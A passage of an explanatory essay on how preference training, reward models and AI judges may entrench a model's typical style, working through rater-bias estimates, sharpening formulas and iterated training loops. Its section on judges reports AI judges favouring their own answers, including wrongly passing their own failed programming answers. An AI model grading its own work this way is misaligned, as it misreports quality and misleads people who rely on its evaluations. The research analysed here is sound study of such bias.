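| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer) | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

Without any tendency towards typical text, the figures would be about 50%. The margin of error is about two points, so only the lowest of the 20 results could easily be due to chance. But these counts don't separate typicality from quality, since a garbled summary will usually be both less probable and less popular. UltraFeedback isn't direct evidence about people, because a machine judge made the choices.

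### One round of training

A slight bias in the ratings can have a big effect on the generator. As described earlier, training in effect weights each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting. Zhang and colleagues use the base model as the reference model, so p is the probability in both roles. Substituting their reward gives

trained probability ∝ p × exp(true utility/β) × exp(α × log(p)/β)

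where ∝ means "is proportional to". The noise has dropped out because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The last factor equals p raised to the power α/β. Among equally good answers the true utility drops out as well, which leaves

trained probability ∝ p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells joke A 60% of the time and joke B 40% of the time, and the jokes are equally funny. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the sixth power gives 0.0467 and 0.0041, and dividing each by their sum gives 92% for joke A and 8% for joke B. With a stronger penalty, such as a β of 0.5, γ would be 2 and the shares would be 69% and 31%. If the raters had no typicality bias, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

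The raters in this example would hardly seem biased. The reward gap between the jokes is 0.5 × (log 0.6 − log 0.4), or about 0.2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will choose joke A 55% of the time. Joke B could keep its 40% share only if it were funny enough for unbiased raters to prefer it 55% of the time. This example covers a single round of training, and companies often run several.

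However, Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas this formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If two answers of 100 tokens differ by 0.1 in the average, they differ by 10 in the total, so an α of 0.57 for the average corresponds to only 0.0057 for the total. With β at 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. If the measured bias is real, γ is still above 1, but the sharpening could be much milder than in the joke example.

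The formula also assumes that preference training starts from the base model. Developers usually start from a version already trained to imitate example answers, and that training can also narrow a model's output. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. A model can learn a cliché from examples like these even if no rater prefers it.

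Models also don't always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four models with people who had answered the same survey questions, and three of the models gave more uniform answers than the people did. On programming problems, the models' solutions ranged from too uniform to too varied, and further training on human examples moved them closer to the human level from both directions. The paper also cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety while learning to imitate examples, and others during preference training. Repetition in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence of typicality bias in its raters.

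### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The HelpSteer estimate depends on treating two equally correct answers as equally good. Wang and colleagues defined correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, but an answer can do that and still be ungrammatical or hard to follow. These flaws also lower an answer's probability under a base model, so a preference for clear writing alone would produce a positive α.

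HelpSteer scores coherence, which covers consistency and clarity of expression, separately from helpfulness. The two scores correlate at 0.63, but Zhang and colleagues did not match on coherence. When Wang and colleagues tested their own models, they used a base model to calculate perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability of the text rises. They treated lower perplexity as a sign of greater coherence, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of measurement for typicality.

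This seems to me the most serious problem with the estimate, and it would be easy to address. Zhang and colleagues could use existing scores to match the pairs on coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as correctness. If α then fell close to zero, clarity would probably explain most of the apparent bias. If it stayed near 0.57, typicality bias would be more plausible, although two answers with the same score on a five-point scale can still differ in quality.

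Better matching could also raise the estimate. Complex answers score slightly higher for helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.24, and may use rarer words. If they do, raters' preference for depth would hide some of their preference for typical wording. But coherence correlates much more strongly with helpfulness, so the present estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

Nvidia's answers add to the difficulty because one model generated them all, picking words partly at random. An unlucky pick can produce an odd word or a broken line of thought. Improbable answers in this collection may therefore often be mistakes rather than original writing, and raters would be right to penalise those mistakes.

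*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range, and that human writing is not the text to which language models assign the highest probability. A single α cannot describe this pattern, because it adds the same reward for every unit increase in log-probability. Raters might prefer more typical answers only up to a point, then find them dull. If most HelpSteer answers fell short of that point, the estimate of α would still be positive.

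### What the raters had seen

A typicality bias would not be evidence of a mere-exposure effect, even if it persisted after better matching. Zhang and colleagues cite mere-exposure research but did not measure how much AI text any rater had read. The bias could come from processing fluency or from a lifetime of reading human prose.

Nvidia hired about 200 raters in the United States for HelpSteer through the data-labelling company Scale AI. Wang and colleagues published in November 2023, so the raters finished within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and some had probably used it. They also saw a good deal of the Nvidia model's writing, since the published collection has 37,120 rated answers, or about 190 per rater. Zhang and colleagues pooled the ratings, so their estimate can't show whether raters' taste for typical wording changed as they rated more answers. The raters had also taken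 a training course with annotated examples, which may have shaped their taste.

OpenAI collected its TL;DR ratings in 2020, when few people had read much AI text, and the preferred summary was usually only slightly more likely to be the more probable one. The tendency was stronger in *HelpSteer2* (2024), for which Nvidia engaged about 1,000 American raters after chatbots had become common. Greater exposure to AI text could explain the difference, but so could the change in task from judging summaries to judging answers to all kinds of prompts. The 2020 ratings are perhaps more useful as a sign that people leaned towards probable text before they had seen much AI writing.

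Recent base models are trained on web text that includes both human and AI writing, so p mixes what is typical of people with what is typical of chatbots. An α of 0.57 could therefore come from raters who like ordinary magazine prose or from raters who have grown fond of ChatGPT's writing. Researchers could partly separate these preferences by measuring typicality with a base model trained only on text written before chatbots became common.

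Asking raters for their reasons probably wouldn't do much to show whether they prefer typical text. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia collected written justifications and had a language model classify them. Stylistic factors appeared in 5.9%, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the qualities Nvidia had asked about, such as helpfulness and clarity. Nvidia's instruction to focus on substance may have worked, but raters who mistake ease of reading for merit would also write that an answer was clear or helpful.

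### Words that models overuse

Typicality under a base model poorly predicts some features of chatbots' style. Chatbots use words such as "delve" much more often than human writers do. If raters prefer these words, they are rewarding something typical of AI but not of people, which comes closer to supporting the feedback argument.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, showed 201 people from India pairs of scientific abstracts. ChatGPT had written both versions, one with at least three of 21 overused words and one with none. Participants had no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, they chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. They also concede that forcing in words that did not fit, such as "surpasses", may have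 made an abstract worse.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a small Llama model continue the same medical abstracts, the base model and one that had gone through instruction and preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the trained model's. Typicality bias would mainly reinforce choices that were already common in the base model, so it does not easily explain such a rise. It could do so only if "nuanced" was already a leading choice in the few places where it fitted.

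Next, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They removed versions that contained the most notorious AI words, then chose 30 pairs that were similar in length but differed greatly in how many other overused words they contained. They recruited 400 people from Africa (90%) and Southeast Asia (10%) because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After discarding careless or very fast responses, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

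Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each participant gave up to 20. They also ran an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between abstracts. It gave the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, calculated from their figures. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 49% to 55%, so the preference could easily be due to chance. They report this result as significant too, but the test they describe seems to compare 52.4% with zero, not with 50%.

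If this preference is real, it could still matter. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, a generator that had written the two versions equally often would come to write the favoured one about 2.6 times as often.

Participants chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have noticed the word and disliked it, as the earlier participants seem to have done with "delve". Juzek and Ward made this comparison only after seeing the data and want more evidence before drawing a conclusion. But if people dislike words they recognise as typical of AI, their ratings would discourage the most noticeable features of AI writing and leave the subtler ones in place.

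Neither experiment recorded how much AI text the participants had read. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may like these words because of their age or dialect, or because people who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. Their earlier study found no evidence that the words are especially common in any one variety of English. The skimming explanation seems plausible for paid raters in a hurry, and it would produce the preference even on their first day of work.

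### Lists, jargon and vague answers

A stylistic bias in a trained model can come from a weaker bias in people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases to the preference data. In the Skywork data, answers with jargon were chosen 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, a much weaker preference than the one for lists mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe Skywork's labels as a hybrid, so people may not have made all of these choices.

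Bharadwaj and colleagues then isolated five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases on average. On average across the five features, a feature's presence correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

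The reward models agreed with people about 85% of the time on lists, so their preference for lists seems to reflect a human one. But on jargon they disagreed with people more than half the time, and jargon correlated less with people's choices in the rewritten pairs than in the original preference data. In ordinary answers, jargon may often accompany expertise, which raters value, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward the jargon itself.

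The same could happen with typical wording. If raters choose clear answers, and clear answers tend to be typical, a reward model may learn to reward typicality even though no rater was biased towards it. The sharpening formula would still apply, since α affects training through the reward model, but the cause would be an error in the reward model rather than the raters' familiarity with AI text.

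Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by giving the reward models extra examples in which an answer with the exaggerated feature lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose by a few points for lists and flattery. The preference data therefore affects these biases, and developers can reduce some of them without changing the raters.

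### Whether raters change as they work

Ratings could also shift because the raters change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who spend a long time with distressing material, such as prompts about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

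They use simple arithmetic to show why a large workforce would not solve the problem. If strained raters make 20% of the choices, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. A rise from 50% to 53% would create a reward gap of about 0.12. Hiring more people averages out individual quirks but not a change that many raters share, so a liking for house style that many raters acquired at work would also survive averaging.

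Under the proposal, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow steadily as the rater sees more distressing content. Nobody has tested this prediction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that a test would require companies' private records of individual raters, and that exposure histories are usually unavailable. Even a steady rise might have another cause, because the mix of prompts a rater receives may change over the same period.

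Distress is also different from familiarity, since a tired moderator might want kinder answers without liking the model's usual prose any better. But researchers could use the same records to test familiarity directly by estimating α separately for each rater's first and last batches.

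## Familiarity in reward models and AI judges

Human raters see only a small part of what a model writes during training, and a reward model scores the rest. Developers also increasingly use AI judges, language models prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes AI judges as standard practice for evaluating models and notes that the judges' verdicts also serve as rewards in training. If reward models and judges give extra credit to familiar text, they could strengthen a house style that no human rater favours.

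Familiarity needs a different definition for a machine. Researchers usually mean low surprise, which they calculate from the probability that a language model gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the surprise is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Many papers instead report perplexity, which is exp(surprise). Here it is 4, meaning the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality using average log-probability, which is surprise with the sign reversed.

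A model can give a high probability to a sentence that never appeared in its training data if the sentence is conventional enough, so low surprise doesn't prove earlier exposure. A finished reward model also doesn't change as it scores answers, so an answer would get the same score whether it came first or ten-thousandth. The model can have something like a typicality bias, but it can't develop a preference for a style while rating, as a human rater might over a six-week contract.

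### Repetition within a prompt

Once training ends, the closest a model comes to repeated exposure is reading the same text several times in one conversation. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested this with four small models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows the average difference in rating between repeated and new statements.

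| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret the rise in Qwen's ratings on every scale as a mere-exposure effect. Gemma's ratings rose most for truth, which looks more like the human tendency to believe repeated claims. But the models could comment on posts or reshare them, so a higher rating may partly reflect consistency with what a model had already written about the statement.

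Repeating a statement in the prompt almost certainly made it easier for all four models to predict, but only two rated it clearly higher. Predictability alone is evidently not enough to raise the rating a model gives a statement.

### Common words in reward models

Christian and colleagues found a different sign of familiarity in reward models. They had ten leading open models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens each) as a one-word answer to a question asking for the greatest, best or worst thing ever. They then checked whether common English words got higher scores.

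| Question | Models that scored common words significantly higher | The same, after allowing for how positive or negative each word is |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The adjustment matters because positive words tend to be common and are also good answers to a question about the best thing ever. It removed most of the effect for that question, but could not remove it for the question about the worst thing ever, where a positive word is usually a bad answer. Many of these models are therefore biased towards common words, but the extent of the bias depends heavily on the question.

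The 2025 paper compares this bias with the mere-exposure effect. The bias resembles the weakest part of Zajonc's evidence, the correlation between how common words are and how favourable they are. It is not comparable to his experiments, because nobody varied how often these reward models had processed a word.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from pretraining. A reward model begins as a language model, which has learned to give common words high probabilities because they often come next. Some of this tendency may remain after developers retrain the model to give scores. Pretraining is a kind of exposure, but on this account the high scores come from learning to predict the next word, and human raters need not have contributed to them.

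Common words may also be better answers. A rater could reasonably prefer a word that everyone knows, and a measure of positive or negative feeling would not capture that preference. The scores also don't follow frequency closely. For example, one model scored "hope" lower than "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

There is better evidence that pretraining can shape a reward model's scores in general. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, starting one from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships,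 such as "love", higher. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words already differed in the same way.

More preference data narrowed the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset is less than a tenth of that size. Another developer's reward models still showed a gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities. The experiment was about values rather than word frequency, so it supports the leakage explanation only indirectly.

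If pretraining does make a reward model favour predictable wording, that wording is favoured twice. The penalty for drifting from the reference model already keeps the generator close to that model's probabilities, and the reward would also rise with similar probabilities. The result would look the same as if human raters had a typicality bias. Christian and colleagues leave open how the reward model's bias and the penalty interact, and one-word answers are a poor guide to how a reward model treats a page of prose.

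### Why judges favour their own writing

AI judges tend to rate their own answers too highly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this with records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's.

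The judges were not told which answers were theirs. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that a judge favours predictable (low-perplexity) text, which its own text usually is. To test this, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these judges also chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. These results are the source of the widely repeated claim that self-preference is a preference for the familiar.

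The test left out GPT-4, which had by far the strongest self-preference of the eight models studied, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values. They added newer Llama models, which also favoured predictable answers more than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' own answers, so the experiment could not show whether predictability explained any self-preference in them.

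Later evidence suggests that familiarity explains only part of AI judges' preference for their own answers. Pombal and colleagues used programming tasks, where software tests establish whether an answer is correct. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, judges wrongly passed their own failed answers 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. On a benchmark for following instructions, the corresponding ratio was 0.94, so no self-preference remained. Familiarity may still explain some of the programming result, since a judge's own answers could have been the most predictable ones within that quarter.

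Whether the judge recognized its own answer separated the programming cases more clearly. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified a failed answer as its own and 0.72 when it did not. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) likewise found that a judge's choices correlated only modestly with differences in perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4), and that a bias towards English answers over Chinese ones remained when perplexity was equal.

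### Following writers and judges through training

All of these judges were finished models, so the results cannot show whether training gave them their taste. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* using two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. In both families, the developers first trained a base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained it on preferences (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). OLMo-2 had a further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

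The worry was that the same training might make a model write more predictably and, as a judge, score predictable writing higher. A model that learned to write more originally would then get no higher scores for it from a judge in the same model family.

Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Eleven were empty, which left 1,389. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured each story's surprise under the base model of the other family, which shared no training with the model that wrote the story. They put the prompt before the story because the opening words of a text are hard to predict without it, which makes short texts look more original than they are. Without the prompt, one OLMo-2 story that consisted of the word "Silence" had scored 6.2 nats.

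Training made the stories more predictable in both families, lowering surprise per token by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Zephyr's surprise fell from 2.11 nats per token to 1.58 after SFT, so the typical probability of each token rose from about 12% to 21%.

Nearly all of this came from imitating examples (SFT), and DPO slightly reversed it. This weakens the case that human preferences make AI writing predictable, at least for these models. But DPO brought the stories closer to a family style. Surprisal was lower under OLMo-2's final model than under its base model, by 0.12 nats for the SFT stories and 0.57 for the DPO stories. Neither of these two models wrote the stories.

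The same seven copies then served as judges, each comparing 200 pairs of stories from the other family. Base models cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers did not ask for written verdicts. They gave each model a sentence that was about to name the better story and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaging over both orders of the stories. They then fitted

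chance of picking a story = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held equal.

Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked that each judge was competent, because a model that cannot judge stories still produces probabilities. Each judge compared 60 intact stories with copies whose words had been shuffled, and had to favour the intact version at least 80% of the time. Without this check, a judge that had only become competent through training could be mistaken for one that had acquired a bias.

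Every judge passed when asked for the better story. When asked for the more creative one, both base models passed and all five trained models failed. Most of the trained models tended to answer "A", but Zephyr's SFT model picked the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". The main results therefore come from asking which story was better.

| Model | Surprise of its stories to the outside model | Change in its chance of calling a story better, per extra nat of surprise | Intact story chosen over scrambled copy as more creative |
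|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.92 nats | −5.7 points | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −4.8 points | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −6.4 points | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −6.9 points | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 2.11 nats | +2.4 points | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | +2.3 points | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +7.6 points | 40% |

OLMo-2's judges slightly favored predictable stories, but so did the base model. For a typical pair, whose stories differed by 0.4 nats, this preference changed by about half a percentage point from the base model to the final one. Zephyr's judges, if anything, favored less predictable stories. Training had clearer effects on other preferences. For example, when the question was about creativity, trained judges gave more weight to length than their base models did.

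Ten prompts are too few to rule out a modest change. The 95% upper bound on the growth in preference for predictable stories was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprise. Nik Khah and Bahreini warn that even these bounds may be too low because there were so few prompts.

Even a small shift in a judge's preference, from 50% to 55% in favour of one story, would create a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 0.1, training on that reward would make a generator write the favoured kind of story about seven times as often as an equally good rival that started out equally common. The experiment therefore makes a strong new bias unlikely in these two families, but it does not show that any remaining bias is harmless. Both families are also small by current standards, and no judge read stories from its own family.

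Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so a judge that preferred predictable stories was hard to distinguish from one that preferred stories by better-trained models. The researchers tried to fix this by using only Zephyr's final model to produce stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking it for improbable stories didn't make them less predictable. Sampling words more randomly did, but one of the four stories the researchers then read contradicted itself, describing a river as missing from a map that showed it. Selecting the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories also turned up broken ones.

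As with the estimate of typicality bias in human ratings, a judge that marks improbable text down may only be penalising mistakes.

### Human stories in front of an AI judge

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They collected 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. 115 people and one AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who or what wrote them.

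People saw little difference between the AI and human stories, rating the AI stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration, or richness of detail. The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. For novelty, its averages were 4.90 for AI stories and 4.20 for human ones, while people's were 3.18 and 3.03.

The judge gave so many top marks that the size of its bias is hard to assess. Every AI story got 5 for creativity, and the human stories averaged 4.90. That gap of 0.10 is no bigger than the gap in people's ratings (3.27 against 3.16), and it is statistically significant only because the judge's scores varied so little. On elaboration, people favoured the AI stories more than the judge did. Each story also had only about two human ratings, too few to measure people's opinion of it precisely.

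The judge's scores fell as perplexity rose on all 11 qualities, including originality and surprise, where one might expect the opposite. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge's ratings of surprise and originality are quite separate from how improbable the words are under the same model. They also suggest that the judge may favour text resembling its own patterns, but they base this on the gap between its scores for AI and human stories. People's ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, so part of the judge's preference may be for coherent stories. Among the AI stories alone, the relationship was very weak and in the opposite direction, though the scores hardly varied.

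The two studies are compatible, because a finished judge can favour predictable AI stories even if its later training did nothing to create that preference. OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories, and reward models carry over other biases from pretraining. Llama 3.3 is also ten times the size of the judges that Nik Khah and Bahreini followed, and may behave differently.

Tutone and colleagues did not compare their judge with its base model. Testing both on the same 200 stories, with the competence check added, would show whether the preference existed before anyone trained the model on human choices. If it did, a developer could not remove it just by recruiting raters who had read less AI text.

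## How collecting ratings on a model's own output could entrench its style

The fifth premise of the feedback argument is that training on ratings strengthens a model's familiar features, which raters then see again in new outputs. When raters compare two outputs from the same model, training on their choices can exaggerate small differences between the outputs. But those choices provide almost no information about the features the outputs share, and a house style consists largely of shared features.

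### What a choice between two similar outputs leaves out

Suppose that a rater compares two AI portraits, and that the reward for each has two parts:

reward = quality + f × s

The reward for a portrait is its quality plus f × s, where s is 1 if the portrait has oily-looking skin and 0 if it doesn't, and f is how much the rater likes oily skin. Portrait A has a quality of 1.5 and portrait B has 0.5, and both have oily skin. If the rater loves the effect, with an f of 2, the rewards are 3.5 and 2.5. If the rater hates it, with an f of −2, they are −0.5 and −1.5. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the rater will choose A 73% of the time whether they love or hate oily skin. Collecting more comparisons between portraits that both have oily skin would therefore not show whether raters like it.

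If every output shares a feature, raters' choices between outputs can't reward or penalize it, even if exposure has changed how much they like it. For example, a rater who is tired of lighthouses can't vote against them when both stories have one. The feature will probably stay about as common as it was, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages change.

Most features are common but not universal. If a feature appears in a share s of outputs and a developer pairs outputs at random, the two outputs differ on that feature in 2 × s × (1 − s) of the pairs. That is half of the pairs when s is 50%, 18% when s is 90% and 2% when s is 99%. New ratings therefore provide less evidence about a style as it becomes more uniform.

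Comparing different models' outputs helps keep one model's style from becoming entrenched. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. Many of those images would lack any one generator's peculiar habit, so the votes could show whether people like it. If all the generators shared a habit, only comparisons with human-made pictures would show this.

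A feature that varies only slightly creates a harder problem, because the reward model may extrapolate from a narrow range. Imagine that glossiness runs from 0 to 10, and that one generator's images all score 8 or 9. If raters choose the glossier of two equally good images 55% of the time, each point of gloss adds 0.2 to the reward. A reward model that assumes a straight line will give a gloss of 9 a reward 1.6 higher than a gloss of 1, and predict that people will choose the glossier image 83% of the time. Nobody has rated a matt image, so the prediction could be completely wrong. With 1,000 pairs, raters who are indifferent to gloss could plausibly choose the glossier image 52% of the time by chance, and over eight points the model would turn that into a predicted preference of 65%.

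New ratings don't necessarily correct a reward model's errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a loop in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the generator's latest outputs. The generator moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and these outputs then dominate the data for the next reward model. They show that this can reinforce the original errors, which was particularly likely in their small experiments when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

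In that analysis, people's preferences stay fixed, so a style can grow stronger over successive rounds without any mere-exposure effect. The proposed remedy adds a penalty to account for how the generator's outputs will change the next reward model. In a test with a small Llama model, the penalty led to better answers than the standard procedure.

### Several rounds of typicality bias

If raters have a typicality bias, a single round of training raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, among equally good answers. We can extend this formula to several rounds, as an illustration and not a finding. Let ρ stand for α/β. In each round,

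new probability ∝ probability under the starting model × typicality^ρ

where typicality is the probability of the answer under whichever model matches the raters' sense of what is typical. Let p be an answer's probability under the original base model. After any number of rounds, its new probability is proportional to p raised to some exponent. The growth of this exponent depends on what raters find typical and on which model each round starts from.

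Suppose first that raters keep judging what is typical by the base model's output, and that each round starts from the last trained model. Each round multiplies the probability by p^ρ, so after k rounds the exponent on p is 1 + kρ.

If raters instead judge typicality by the previous model's output, typicality has the same exponent as that model. Each round then multiplies the exponent by 1 + ρ, so after k rounds it is (1 + ρ)^k.

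Developers may also restart each round from the original base model while raters' sense of what is typical follows the previous round's model. The new exponent is then 1 plus ρ times the old one, which gives 1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^k after k rounds. As the rounds continue, this sum approaches 1/(1 − ρ) if ρ is below 1 and grows without limit if ρ is 1 or more.

The table applies these formulas to two equally funny jokes that the base model tells 60% and 40% of the time, with ρ = 0.5. It also includes the case where taste stays fixed and every round restarts from the base model.

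| Raters' sense of the typical | Each round starts from | Joke A after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original base | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Fixed | Last model | 64.8% | 80.5% | 91.9% |
| Follows the last model | Last model | 64.8% | 95.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Follows the last model | Original base | 64.8% | 69.0% | 69.2% |

Mere exposure operates only in the last two rows, where seeing the model's output changes what raters like. The second row shows that a style can become much stronger even when raters' tastes stay the same. The choice of starting model also matters more than the change in taste. The style strengthens less when tastes shift toward the model's output but each round restarts from the base model than when tastes stay fixed but each round builds on the last.

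The last two rows also assume that raters judge what is typical entirely by the latest model's log-probabilities. Suppose instead that they give those a weight of 0.1 and the base model's a weight of 0.9. If each round starts from the previous round's model, joke A reaches 82.1% after five rounds. A developer would struggle to distinguish that from the 80.5% it reaches when raters' sense of what is typical never changes.

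A ρ of 0.5 may also be far too high. The α that Zhang and colleagues estimated implies a ρ of about 0.057 for 100-token answers when β is 0.1. At that ρ, if each round builds on the last, joke A's share after five rounds would be 62.7% with fixed taste and 63.1% with taste that follows the model. If each round restarts from the base and taste follows the model, it would be 60.6%.

Satiation would make ρ negative, since raters would prefer whatever the latest model produces less often. With a ρ of −0.5 and taste that follows the model, five rounds would bring the jokes to 50.3% and 49.7% if each round builds on the last, or to 56.6% and 43.4% if each restarts from the base. Raters who come to like a style and later tire of it could therefore strengthen it in early rounds and weaken it afterwards, but only while some outputs still lacked it.

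### Training on the outputs that people pick

Ratings can also influence a model without a reward model. Many image generators show users four pictures and let them choose one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains images that Midjourney users chose this way, and developers can train new generators on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers repeat this process.

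In one theory, each user sees K images from the current model and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the image's reward. The next model is then trained to imitate the chosen images. When K is very large, each round multiplies an image's probability by exp(r), then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. After t rounds the factor is exp(t × r), the same as in ordinary preference training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of choosing images therefore have the same effect as one round of preference training with β = 0.1.

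The process is slower when users choose from fewer images. Suppose that 60% of the images are glossy and that gloss adds 0.2 to the reward. One round of picking raises the glossy share to 64.7% if users choose from a very large number of images, but only to 62.4% if they choose between two.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward of the model's outputs rises most in rounds where rewards vary most, and that this variation eventually disappears. The model ends up producing only the highest-reward images that the original model could make. Raters' taste stays fixed throughout, as in the second row of the table. If part of the reward came from familiarity before the first round, the loop would amplify that part along with the rest.

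One experiment illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, using an image classifier in place of human raters. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator's output became almost entirely aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it scored as most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any category, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, so the mix of categories still grew more uneven. A house style could emerge in the same way if raters reward clarity and one kind of picture tends to be clearer.

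Adding real pictures prevented most of this. When they made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

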